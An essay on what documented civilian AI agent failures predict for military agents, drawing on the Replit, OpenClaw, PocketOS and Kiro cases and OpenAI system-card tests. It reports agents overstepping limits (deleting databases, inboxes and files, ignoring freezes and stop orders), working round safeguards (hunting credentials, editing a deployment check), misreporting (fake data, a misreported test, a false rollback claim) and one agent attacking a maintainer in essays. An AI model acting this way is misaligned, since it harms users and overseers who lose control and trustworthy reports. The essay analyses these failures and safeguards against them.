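# What civilian AI agent failures predict for military use

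## AI agents, their civilian record and the military question

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by using tools such as a database, a web browser or an email account. A language model on its own, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, only produces text in reply to text. It can explain how to cancel an order, while an agent with access to the shop's order system can cancel it. Companies and individuals have let agents write software, run shops and answer customers, and journalists and researchers have documented some of their failures in detail. Armed forces, above all that of the United States, now use similar agents for staff work, planning, supply and intelligence. How much the civilian failures predict about military ones remains disputed.

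*Building effective agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes most agents as models that use tools in a loop, with feedback from their surroundings at each step. The model starts with instructions and a list of the tools it may use. It then produces a tool call, which is a request for one action in another system, such as running a command or placing an order. Software around the model carries out the call and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and produces the next call, until the task is complete, the run reaches a step limit, or the agent stops to ask a human. An agent that restocks an office's printer paper might look up the stock, find two boxes left, open the supplier's price list and place an order. The model chooses these steps as it goes. *Building effective agents* calls a system a workflow if programmers fix the steps in advance, and keeps the word "agent"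 for models that direct their own steps.

Each step an agent takes starts from the result of the one before, so an early mistake can grow, which is why the engineers warn of compounding errors. One common source of mistakes is hallucination, in which a model presents something it has invented as fact. A reader may catch a chatbot's hallucination on the screen, but an agent can act on its own hallucination before anyone has read it, for example by placing an order based on an invented stock figure. When several agents work together, a hallucination can also spread from one to another. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber security agencies from five allied countries, includes a scenario in which agents produce hallucinated output and other agents later in the process accept it as true.

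### Instructions and permissions

An instruction is text that the model reads, while a permission is what the surrounding system allows an agent to do, whatever its instructions say. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to tidy a folder without deleting anything. The instruction makes deletion less likely, but a model that misreads it or loses track of it can still run the delete command. If the programmer instead sets a rule that denies the command, the software between the model and the computer blocks it.

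Anthropic makes the same distinction in the manual for its coding agent, Claude Code. Instructions influence what the model tries, while the program around the model enforces the permission rules. A rule can allow an action, require human approval, or deny it, and a denial overrides the other two. Deny rules match the wording of a command, so a rule against one way of deleting files may miss another. Where a limit has to hold, Anthropic advises using a sandbox, a closed-off area in which the operating system blocks access.

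In August 2026, an AI assistant booking gym classes for its user reserved some of them further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, according to ABC News in Australia. The booking system evidently accepted the change. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it.

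### The dispute over what counts as an agent

Sellers and officials use the word "agent" far more loosely than engineers do. At an Anthropic conference in May 2025, the programmer Simon Willison complained that every talk used the word dozens of times without defining it, until one workshop leader offered "models using tools in a loop", which Willison (2025) found acceptable. *Lost in Definition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the definitions that leading firms publish and finds that all require some autonomy but agree on little else. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while the consultancy McKinsey suggests that customer-service chatbots are rudimentary agents. In *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, Rickli and Knappe (2026) describe the resulting "agent washing", in which vendors relabel old products as agents. They cite an estimate that only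 about 130 of the thousands of firms claiming to sell agentic AI actually did so.

CSIS is concerned about testing and procurement. A defence buyer who asks for "agentic capabilities" without saying what the system must do may receive little more than a chatbot, or a system with more autonomy than the buyer realised. Vague labels also make it harder to compare civilian and military cases. When a coding agent deletes a database, the incident is strong evidence about a military "assistant" with the same permissions but weak evidence about a military "agent" that only drafts reports. CSIS proposes that agencies classify systems by where they fit in the work, what they can start without approval and who answers for the result. Those facts are a much better guide to whether a failure could recur than the name on the product.

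### The exchange of April 2026

The dispute over civilian failures became public in April 2026, when Breaking Defense published *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*. Staff at the US Department of Defense had built over 103,000 agents in less than five weeks with Agent Designer, a Google tool on the department's GenAI.mil platform, and were using them about 180,000 times a week. Some of the most popular agents draft after-action reports and staff estimates, which are formal assessments of what an operation would require. A human user is supposed to check each draft before submitting it.

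Breaking Defense contrasted this with three civilian mishaps that sceptics cite. Amazon's coding agent Kiro reportedly deleted a software service in order to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage. Another agent proposed a change to a public programming resource, and when the programmer in charge refused it, the agent published essays accusing him of prejudice against AIs. A third agent, which ran a vending machine for the *Wall Street Journal*, bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes".

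Pentagon officials gave three answers. One official, speaking anonymously, cited the agents' authorisation to operate at Impact Level 5, a security level that covers unclassified work, as proof that they met rigorous controls. The glossary of NIST, the standards body, defines this authorisation as a senior official's decision to let a system run and explicitly accept the risk, given an agreed set of security and privacy controls. Such a decision is good evidence that somebody has examined the controls and taken responsibility, but it does little to show that an agent will do its task correctly. In Breaking Defense's account, each of the three mishaps involved an agent doing something unwelcome with access it already had, not an intruder or a data leak.

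Robert Malpass, a deputy chief in the Pentagon's digital and AI office, gave a more relevant answer when he praised the test and evaluation team for its work on the safety and reliability of AI in the department's workflows. But he cited no results, and his superiors had been pressing for faster deployment. In the Department of War's January AI strategy (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listed authorisations to operate and test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does something other than what people intend. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes a speech in which Hegseth said the department now treated barriers in these areas as operational risks. He may have been attacking only delays in testing, not testing itself,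 but the strategy also orders monthly reports on the speed of deployment, which will make it harder for testers who find a problem to hold a system back.

The last answer came from Andrew Mapes, another senior official in the same office, who said that not taking risks meant risking being surpassed by adversaries. He may be right about that danger, but his argument is about how much failure to tolerate and doesn't address how often agents fail. Other officials gave more everyday reasons for haste. Defense One's *Pentagon leaders love agentic AI. But it’s giving cyber criminals nation-state-like powers* (2026) relays the leaders' claim that staff compress weeks of work into hours, and an official quoted by DefenseScoop (2026) said that the department had lost some very good people through a resignation programme. The gains are uncertain too. In June, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Fortune*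 that fewer than half of the department's employees were using AI, and that nobody had yet established whether the work it produced was any good.

Caution also came from inside the Pentagon. On 30 April the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency and part of the Pentagon, joined the release of the five-country guidance and encouraged defence organisations to adopt its safeguards. In the guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. Drafting an after-action report might count as low-risk, but the work of all 103,000 agents might not.

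The sceptics' case is also incomplete. Three anecdotes show that such failures can happen, but not how often, and none of them took place in an armed force. Somebody still has to show, case by case, that what went wrong at Amazon or in a newsroom could go wrong on a military network.

### When a civilian failure transfers

A civilian failure transfers to military use if its cause is present there, the conditions that triggered it also occur there, and no military safeguard stops it. If any of these is not true, the failure does not transfer, however alarming it was in civilian use. The consequences determine how much harm a recurrence would do, but not how likely it is.

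A scenario from the five-country guidance shows how the test works. An organisation gives an agent that installs security patches permission to write almost anywhere on company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the record that an investigator would need. This happens because the agent's permissions are far wider than its task requires and nothing checks who is asking. A military network could easily have both weaknesses, though only an inspection of that network would show whether it does. The trigger is a malicious insider, and armed forces have had those. As a safeguard, the guidance recommends that agents have no write access to logs and that a human approve any request to delete them. The failure transfers to a military base only if the base does not follow this advice. How much it matters depends on what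 was in the logs, which might be a week of routine traffic or the only trace of a foreign intrusion.

The easiest question to answer is often whether the cause of a civilian failure is also present in military use. The Pentagon buys commercial models, including Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and Hegseth's strategy calls for the newest ones to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. The military therefore gets the weaknesses of the models themselves, such as hallucination, along with any improvements. Causes in permissions, the surrounding software or an office's habits may well be absent. Safeguards are the hardest part for an outsider to judge because armed forces have good reasons not to publish how theirs work, so many verdicts will have to stay conditional.

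Civilian and military use differ in stakes, adversaries, oversight and tempo, and each difference can help or hurt. The stakes will rise as agents move to more sensitive work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said in Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) that agents would start on unclassified networks before moving to classified and top secret ones. An error there could kill people or expose secrets, but that risk also justifies checks that a shop would not pay for.

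Adversaries have good reason to try prompt injection, which means planting text that an agent will read and treat as an instruction. But a closed network keeps out much of that text, and soldiers expect deception more than most retailers do.

Military oversight includes ranks, formal reviews and a named person who answers for each decision, which ought to catch errors. But rank can also discourage people from speaking up, and CSIS asks whether junior officers will feel able to question a plan that a machine recommends.

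The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* promises commanders options "within seconds" from a system that does not itself select or strike targets. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (Friar and Payne, 2025), a Pentagon-sponsored report, acknowledges that agents may work faster than people can monitor them. In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, Annett and Giordano (2025) reply that human commanders are valuable partly because they can change the pace. Much staff work also leaves more time for a second look than there is when an online customer is waiting for an answer.

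Most of the public evidence on military use comes from the United States, with scattered accounts from elsewhere. Rickli and Knappe describe Ukraine's forces using software from the American company Palantir to map the probable positions of Russian artillery, tanks and troops. The software uses AI to support human decisions, so this example offers little evidence about how agents fail. Rickli and Knappe also expect adoption to vary with each military's culture and its view of how much human control is enough. Other armies may lack some of the safeguards that work in an American headquarters and have others of their own.

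## The Replit database deletion and orders not to act

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live business database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change software or its data. The user had told the agent about the freeze. Armed forces also rely on orders not to act. An air-defence unit under weapons hold, for example, may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. A headquarters needs to know why the Replit agent broke the freeze before it gives an agent a similar order.

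### Lemkin's trial of Replit

The user was Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders. Replit lets customers build an application by describing it in ordinary language, which programmers call vibe coding. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) uses his posts to recount his trial of the service. On 12 July he wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours. Five days later he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, and reported spending $607.70 in three and a half days on top of his $25 monthly plan.

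On 18 July Lemkin's mood changed, and he complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and reports and had misreported a unit test, an automatic check on one piece of code. Then the database was deleted. It held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune, and Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" to prevent any change to the live system.

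The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, meaning a return to an earlier saved state, was impossible. He tried one anyway and it worked, so the loss was temporary. On 20 July he attempted another code freeze, and by his account the agent broke it within seconds. He wrote that there is "no way to enforce a code freeze" in such apps. In a video he described a 4,000-record database that the agent had filled with fictional people. He said he had told it eleven times in capital letters "not to do this". He was probably talking about the invented data rather than the freeze, because The Register reports the remark straight after the fictional people.

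Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced automatic separation of the development database, where programmers try things out, from the production database, which holds the live data. He also promised better rollback and a planning mode in which the agent could discuss the code without changing it. The separation and the planning mode limit what the agent can reach, and rollback repairs damage afterwards, so none of these measures requires the agent to become more obedient.

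### The agent's confession

Masad confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data. The wording of the freeze is less certain. The Stack points out that Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders cannot check how long before the deletion he gave the order, or whether another of his instructions conflicted with it. The Stack also notes that the word "production" overstated the status of a quickly made test project.

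The agent's own explanation is even weaker evidence. When Lemkin questioned it, it replied that it had panicked in response to empty queries, run commands without authorisation and violated explicit instructions. A model can read the record of its own tool calls, so it may well be right about which commands it ran, and a log can confirm that but not whether it panicked. The model wrote its explanation afterwards, in reply to an angry question, and a story of panic and remorse fits such a conversation.

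Some of what the agent wrote was wrong or doubtful. Its claim about rollback was false. It also confessed to destroying "months of work in seconds", although Lemkin had first tried Replit only about a week earlier. An investigator could still use its mention of empty queries as a lead and check the log for queries that came back empty just before the deletion. A military inquiry would also do well to keep the tool calls and treat the agent's account of its motives as more output from the system under investigation.

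### How an order not to act loses its force

An order to freeze is only a sentence or two in the long text that a model reads before each step. That text also contains the task, and every error message and half-finished step gives the model another reason to continue with it. Nothing in the model guarantees that it will obey the freeze.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model family released in July 2026, describes this contest. The company attributes most overstepping in coding work to overeagerness to finish the task and a permissive reading of instructions. The largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tended to assume that an action was allowed unless it was explicitly and unambiguously prohibited. Standing instructions that stressed persistence could make the problem worse. A staff officer who tells an agent to keep going until the plan is complete may therefore weaken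 an earlier order to leave part of it alone.

An agent can also remember an order but fail to see that an action falls outside it. In one case inside OpenAI, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on shared hardware. Sol could not find machines with those names where it looked, so it chose three others without asking. It killed the processes running on them and later acknowledged that unsaved work on one might be gone. The user had not forbidden Sol from deleting those three, presumably because an action so far from the request had not occurred to them.

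Sometimes the agent is wrong about what a command will do. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, users reported in July 2026 that Sol had deleted their files, and one of them, the investor Matt Shumer, lost almost everything on his Mac. Computers use a label called HOME to mark where a user's personal files are. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding-agent team, as explaining that in the most common pattern, the model tried to point this label at a temporary folder and then mistakenly deleted the real HOME. An instruction to spare the user's files would have helped little in those cases, because the agent was apparently trying to clear a temporary folder.

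### The instruction that OpenClaw lost

An order can also drop out of the text the model reads. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session fills the window, the software around the model replaces older material with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. Tom's Hardware compares this to saving a photograph as a JPEG, which makes the file smaller but permanently loses some detail.

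In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs work at Meta on making AI do what people intend, described how OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, began deleting her email. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction.

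Yue's screenshots show that she asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 pm, told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, and one of its commands included a note about looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue ran to the computer to stop it by hand. The extent of the loss is unclear. Fortune (2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford as saying that the agent had deleted an entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records an attempt to delete emails. One command in the screenshots targeted messages older than 15 February that were not on a keep list, so "entire" is probably too strong.

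Compaction explains why the deletion started but poorly explains why it continued, because the orders to stop had just been given. The screenshots do not show whether the model read the orders and continued or the software delivered them too late. Yue was also unsure why the deletion started. In replies reported in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one.

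The agent afterwards offered to save Yue's order as a permanent rule. That would help with compaction if the software reloaded the rule each time, but read-only access to the mailbox would have been much safer. She had asked for suggestions, which an agent can make without permission to delete.

This failure could easily happen in a headquarters. Staff work involves long sessions and many documents, so an agent there would often fill its context window. A trial on a small sample would miss the problem, just as Yue's did.

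### What newer models do

Models have improved since Lemkin's trial, though not steadily. In OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6, the test that comes closest to measuring unauthorised destruction places a user's changes and data in the agent's workspace and checks whether the agent overwrites them while doing something else. Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, against 0.88 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. On a stricter measure, which also requires the agent to complete the task correctly, both scored 0.44. Sol's lower score for avoiding overwrites may be partly because OpenAI trained caution into the model instead of relying on extra cautionary text in the prompt, as it had before.

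OpenAI also replayed real internal coding tasks with both models, and another AI system graded how far each model had overstepped. Sol more often reached the third of four severity levels, which covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI says the absolute rates were low and advises users to supervise the agent over long tasks. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, disagrees with both points. He reads the published rate for circumventing restrictions as about one coding task in 400, which he considers a lot. He also observes that users are supervising less and less because that is the point of having an agent.

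GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did much better than Sol. In a replay of 54,218 internal tasks, OpenAI counted 34 flags at the third level or above for Astra and 73 for Sol. The company also tested both models in simulated workplaces full of ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files, first without a written policy on when to ask the user for approval and then with one.

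| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

These figures are good evidence that written orders can help. A one-page policy more than halved Sol's overall rate of overstepping and eliminated its destructive actions in this test. But the policy was far less effective against other kinds of overstepping, and it made almost no difference to how often Astra let data out. The tests are deliberately difficult, so the percentages do not predict how often either model would misbehave in an ordinary office.

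Other tests began just after the model had been blocked. After a blocking error or warning, Sol looked for another route to its goal in 64 per cent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra in 19 per cent. When a second model had reviewed and blocked a command, Sol tried to get round the block in 5 per cent of runs and Astra in none. Astra's reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in a test, which could have made its results look better than its usual behaviour. When OpenAI excluded the replayed cases where either model had shown this suspicion, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol.

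One of Astra's remaining failures closely resembles a broken freeze. A user asked for emergency changes and told the agent to deploy them directly from an unreviewed version of the code. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main version, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception and tried again. The safeguard was built into the software, but it was little stronger than an instruction because the agent could rewrite it. The user's urgency probably contributed too, and a military staff under pressure would make many urgent requests.

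### Weapons hold and the code freeze

US air-defence units work under one of three standing fire orders, which military doctrine calls weapons control statuses. Under weapons free, a unit may fire at any target not positively identified as friendly. Under weapons tight, the normal status, it may fire only at targets identified as hostile. Under weapons hold, the strictest status, it may fire only in self-defence or when ordered by the proper higher authority. A commander declares a status for a particular area and time. A separate emergency order, "hold fire", stops firing that is already under way.

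Lemkin's freeze resembles weapons hold, and Yue's frantic messages resemble "hold fire". The difference between weapons free and weapons tight is useful for thinking about Sol. Weapons free permits firing on a target that nobody has identified, while weapons tight forbids it. Sol acted as if under weapons free, treating whatever was not clearly forbidden as permitted. The owner of those virtual machines surely expected something closer to weapons tight, under which an agent that cannot find the right target leaves the others alone.

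A firing unit that loses all contact with its headquarters keeps following the last rules it received, but an agent that loses an instruction when its context is compacted follows only what the summary kept, which may include the task but not its limits.

A weapons hold is comparable to Lemkin's code freeze when it exists only as words given to an agent. If a headquarters had an agent that could send launch commands, and used a prompt to tell it that weapons hold was in force, that order would be about as reliable as Lemkin's freeze. There is no public evidence that any armed force does this, and the Pentagon says its battle-management agents neither select nor strike targets.

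The analogy weakens when a crew, a console or a physical interlock must also act before a launch. A crew hears the status over its own channels and can refuse a command that contradicts it. An interlock keeps the launch circuit open whatever the agent sends. People and consoles can also fail, as when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. They add less protection if the crew learns the status from the agent's summary, because the summary may omit an order that has dropped out of the agent's context.

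An order not to act is more likely to rely on words alone in desk work. A logistics officer might tell an agent to prepare a fuel order but not to place it before the commander signs, or an intelligence section might tell one not to send a report to an ally yet. No crew or interlock enforces these instructions. Unless the ordering or messaging system has its own approval step, only the agent's interpretation of the instruction keeps it from placing the order or sending the report.

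### Permission error or disobedience

Many engineers would object to calling any of this disobedience. On their view, somebody gave an unreliable program the power to delete things, and it eventually did. The Stack leans towards this view of the Replit case, asking whether anyone should use such an agent on a serious project without robust backups or a separate copy for testing. According to ForkLog, Yue called her own case a "rookie mistake", in which she came to trust the agent during a test and then gave it access to her real inbox. Sottiaux found that Sol's file deletions were most common when users had given it full access and switched off both the sandbox and the automatic review of commands.

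The two readings lead to different predictions. If these were permission errors, the deletions should stop wherever somebody removes the agent's permission to delete, whichever model is in use, and a better model on a badly configured network should help only modestly. Armed forces that control access strictly would then have little to fear from this kind of failure. If the cause is a tendency in the model to overstep, deletion rates should vary between models with the same permissions, and some agents should try to get around barriers.

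The evidence partly supports each view. Sol and Astra behaved very differently in the same test environments, so the model matters a great deal. Agents have also worked around barriers. When a job could not read its files, Sol searched the computer's hidden stores for login credentials and copied them to another machine, although the user had asked only for the job to keep running. But in each of these cases, the surrounding system had a gap that made the workaround possible.

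The permission reading is more useful to a military buyer, because an administrator can remove access today and check that it is gone, while nobody can inspect a model and confirm that it will stop when told to. This reading helps less when the agent's job requires making changes. An agent that updates supply records all day needs write access, so a freeze on those records has to remove that access for a set period, through a control that the agent cannot edit. Setting this up requires an administrator and some time, whereas typing the freeze into the chat takes seconds. Busy staff who rely on the typed instruction instead will recreate the conditions of Lemkin's trial.

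## Deleted data, recovery time and actions that cannot be undone

Lemkin got his database back because the rollback worked. Other deletions led to a 13-hour outage, a lost weekend for car rental firms and, in a case that probably involved no AI, a television season that editors must cut again from scratch. The outcomes depended mostly on how soon somebody noticed, whether a usable copy existed and how long people took to retrieve it, and little on how much data was deleted. The same would be true of an agent's error in an armed force, except that some military losses cannot be restored from a backup.

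### Amazon's Kiro outage

The outage that sceptics of the Pentagon's agents cite began in December 2025, after engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, let the company's AI tool Kiro make changes to a live system. The *Financial Times*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the software and settings in which a service runs. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) covers both that report and Amazon's reply. Amazon blamed user error and called the AI tool's involvement a coincidence. It said Kiro normally asks for authorisation before acting, but the employee using it had broader permissions than expected.

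Amazon also stressed that the interruption was limited to Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. The region was in mainland China, according to an Amazon statement quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* (2026).

The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not say in its statement how long it lasted or whether Kiro had chosen to delete the environment. An over-broad permission can make a deletion possible, and an agent's tendency to choose drastic repairs can then cause it. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same damage, though few engineers asked to change a live service would start by deleting it. The accounts do contradict each other on whether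 there had been an earlier disruption. Employees told the newspaper that this was at least the second recent one involving the company's AI tools, and Amazon called the claim of a second event entirely false.

Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. A military network could easily contain a role with overly broad permissions too, so the same cause may well lead to failures there. The outcome was mild because engineers could rebuild what Kiro had deleted. No public account mentions lost customer data.

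### How much PocketOS recovered

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

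The agent was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the software, when it found that a login credential did not match. It looked for another way in and came across a token, a kind of digital key, in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web addresses, but it gave access to his entire account at Railway, the company's cloud supplier. The agent used it to delete a storage volume, which took nine seconds. The volume turned out to hold the live database and its backups.

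Accounts disagree about how much data was recovered. Crane wrote that he had restored the most recent recoverable backup, which was three months old, and that every later booking was gone. On Saturday morning customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, also describes an old backup, a restoration that took more than three days and significant gaps in the data. But Abdelwahab of Railway wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company had recovered the database and that the customer was back "with all their data".

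The dates explain most of this. Crane wrote his first post on the Saturday, when Railway could not yet tell him whether recovery was possible. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full". Information Age also reports his announcement. IANS did not mention it on 4 May, so its account probably rests on Crane's first post. PocketOS most likely ran on an old backup over the weekend before it got the recent data back. Neither company has published a check of the restored records, and somebody presumably had to merge them with the bookings taken in the meantime.

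The recent data survived because Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, in case a data centre burns down or its hardware fails. According to Abdelwahab, the agent's call had also marked the customer's backups as deleted, which made them look unavailable on the screen. PocketOS waited more than two days for the recovery. TechRound reports that Railway's founder, Jake Cooper, said it took about 30 minutes once engineers began work.

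### The television season

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported, from unnamed sources, that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The production company, Mastiff, had supposedly given the agent access to the server that held the edited episodes. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed the sources' estimate that many hundreds of days of work had been lost. The broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

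The claim that an AI agent deleted the season has not held up. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, first said it was unclear what had happened. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) reports that by the following day TV4 had investigated and blamed "the human factor" at the production company and "not AI". *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports the same finding. TV4 has an interest in how the story looks, and the news reports give no details of its investigation. But a finding TV4 put its name to is still stronger evidence than an anonymous tip, and the season should not count as an agent failure without better evidence.

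Lindqvist said the big problem was a backup that had not worked, which the company seems to have discovered only when it needed it. The raw footage survived, so the editors can remake the season, but not in time for November.

### A formula for the cost

A simple formula separates the things that made these cases turn out differently:

*cost of an error = harm per hour × (hours to notice + hours to restore) + what can never be restored*

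The two times in brackets add up to the recovery time. Hours to restore include time spent waiting for somebody who knows how to do the restoration. The harm can be measured in money, idle vehicles or lives, as long as the whole sum uses the same unit.

Recovery from the Kiro incident took 13 hours, if the *Financial Times* is right. The harm per hour was small, because customers could not look at their cloud spending, and the last term was about zero. In October 2025 a bug in Amazon's automation software caused an outage of similar length, 15 hours, but the harm per hour was much greater because it disrupted Alexa, Snapchat and the payment service Venmo.

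PocketOS noticed the deletion almost at once, and Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. Restoring the recent data took until 27 April, so the recovery time was roughly 60 hours. If Railway's engineers had started immediately and needed the same half-hour, it would have been 40 minutes. At a constant harm per hour, the deletion would then have done about one-ninetieth as much harm. The actual reduction would have been greater, because the data would have been back before the rental counters opened on Saturday. The last term was close to zero if Railway restored everything, but if IANS's account is right, it included every booking from three months that nobody could reconstruct.

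The formula is rough because harm seldom arrives at a steady rate, as the Saturday rush shows. It also estimates the harm from one error without accounting for how often such errors occur. It is still good enough to show where military cases differ.

### A draft, a shipment and a strike

Suppose an agent writes an after-action report that puts the wrong battalion at a bridge. While the report is a draft, the mistake does almost no harm per hour, and an officer who spots it can fix it in a minute. It becomes harder to fix once the report circulates, because other staffs copy the sentence into their own documents and every copy has to be corrected, including those that nobody remembers making. The mistake causes no irreversible harm until somebody acts on it, perhaps by sending fuel to the bridge for a battalion that isn't there.

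A shipment is harder to correct. In an invented example, an agent booking transport enters the wrong port for a container of engine parts, and 20 trucks will stand idle from day five without them. The staff notice the mistake on day four. Unloading the container, finding another ship and sailing to the right port takes ten more days, so the parts arrive on day 14. They are undamaged but nine days late, and the unit has lost 180 truck-days of use.

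If the trucks were supposed to move a force on day seven, the delivery on day 14 is too late, because the force has either moved without them or not moved at all. Every part is now in the right place, but the main loss belongs in the last term of the formula. An error that is reversible in principle can therefore have permanent effects, as the Swedish producers found when they still had all their footage but no time to edit it.

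Noticing sooner helps only if a remedy is fast enough. The remedy added to the example in the table is a reserve of the same parts, which an aircraft can deliver in three days.

| Staff notice on | Remedy | Parts arrive on | Truck-days lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 4 | Reroute by sea, 10 days | Day 14 | 180 |
| Day 0, after sailing | Reroute by sea, 10 days | Day 10 | 100 |
| Day 4 | Fly out the reserve, 3 days | Day 7 | 40 |
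| Day 2 | Fly out the reserve, 3 days | Day 5 | 0 |

If ships are the only transport, even an alarm raised on the day of sailing comes too late. When the aircraft is also available, two days of inattention can be made up by using the flight, but four days leave the trucks idle for two days.

A strike that kills people in the wrong building has no restoration time, because the deaths cannot be undone. A quick alarm may still prevent a second strike and bring rescuers sooner. An agent could contribute to such a strike without controlling a weapon, for example by putting an outdated address into a summary that a targeting officer trusts. The address is easy to correct until somebody fires, but a review the next morning, which would be quick enough for most reports, could come hours too late.

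Military losses can be larger than commercial ones, and money cannot make up for some of them, such as a soldier's death or a missed chance to withdraw. A court or an insurer can put a price on what a rental firm loses on a disrupted Saturday, and Crane contacted lawyers soon after the deletion. A military opponent can also deliberately increase the harm per hour by attacking while the trucks stand idle.

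### Reversible staff work and reserves

Much military work consists of preparing schedules, briefings and drafts at headquarters rather than carrying out strikes. A mistake in one of these documents often does no more harm than it would in an insurance office. If an agent deletes a set of slides, somebody can restore the previous day's version. It would therefore be badly wrong to forecast that each of the Pentagon's 103,000 agents is likely to cause a disaster.

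Armed forces are also better prepared for loss than most businesses. They expect an enemy to destroy vehicles and cut communications, so they hold spare parts, keep units in reserve and practise working without their computers. An army that is prepared to lose a convoy to a missile could probably also cope if an agent sent one to the wrong port. PocketOS, by contrast, relied on a single supplier for both its live data and its recent backups.

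That argument is convincing for an isolated mistake but weaker when an agent repeats one, because planners size their reserves for the losses they expect. An agent that misreads a port code could, in a single afternoon, misdirect every shipment that uses that code. Spare parts used to cover an agent's mistakes are also no longer available to replace what is lost to enemy attacks.

A reserve is useful only if the same error cannot reach it. PocketOS lost its database and the backups stored with it in one call, and recovered using a copy that the call had not erased. An armed force could create the same weakness by letting one agent edit the records of both its shipments and its emergency stock. An error could then leave staff with no reliable record of where the spare parts were, even if the parts themselves were untouched. Before relying on reserves as protection against agent errors, a commander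 would want to know which people and agents can change the reserve records.

### Sahoo's irreversibility budget

Reserves help after the damage. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a way to stop a military agent before it has done too much that nobody can undo. Each tool call has an irreversibility score between 0 and 1. Reading a database scores 0, because it changes nothing, while transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. Software keeps a running total:

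*irreversibility used = score of call 1 + score of call 2 + … + score of the latest call*

The commander sets a budget for the mission. When the total reaches this budget, the agent must pause and ask a human for new authorisation. It must also show the calls it plans to make and how much of the budget they would use, so that an operator can intervene early.

The budget suits cases that ordinary approvals miss, where many small, authorised steps add up to a commitment that nobody intended. A supply agent might place 50 minor orders that score 0.1 each. No single order would alarm anyone, but together they reach a budget of 5.0, and the agent stops. For groups of agents, Sahoo adds a shared budget to stop them from jointly doing what no single agent is allowed to do.

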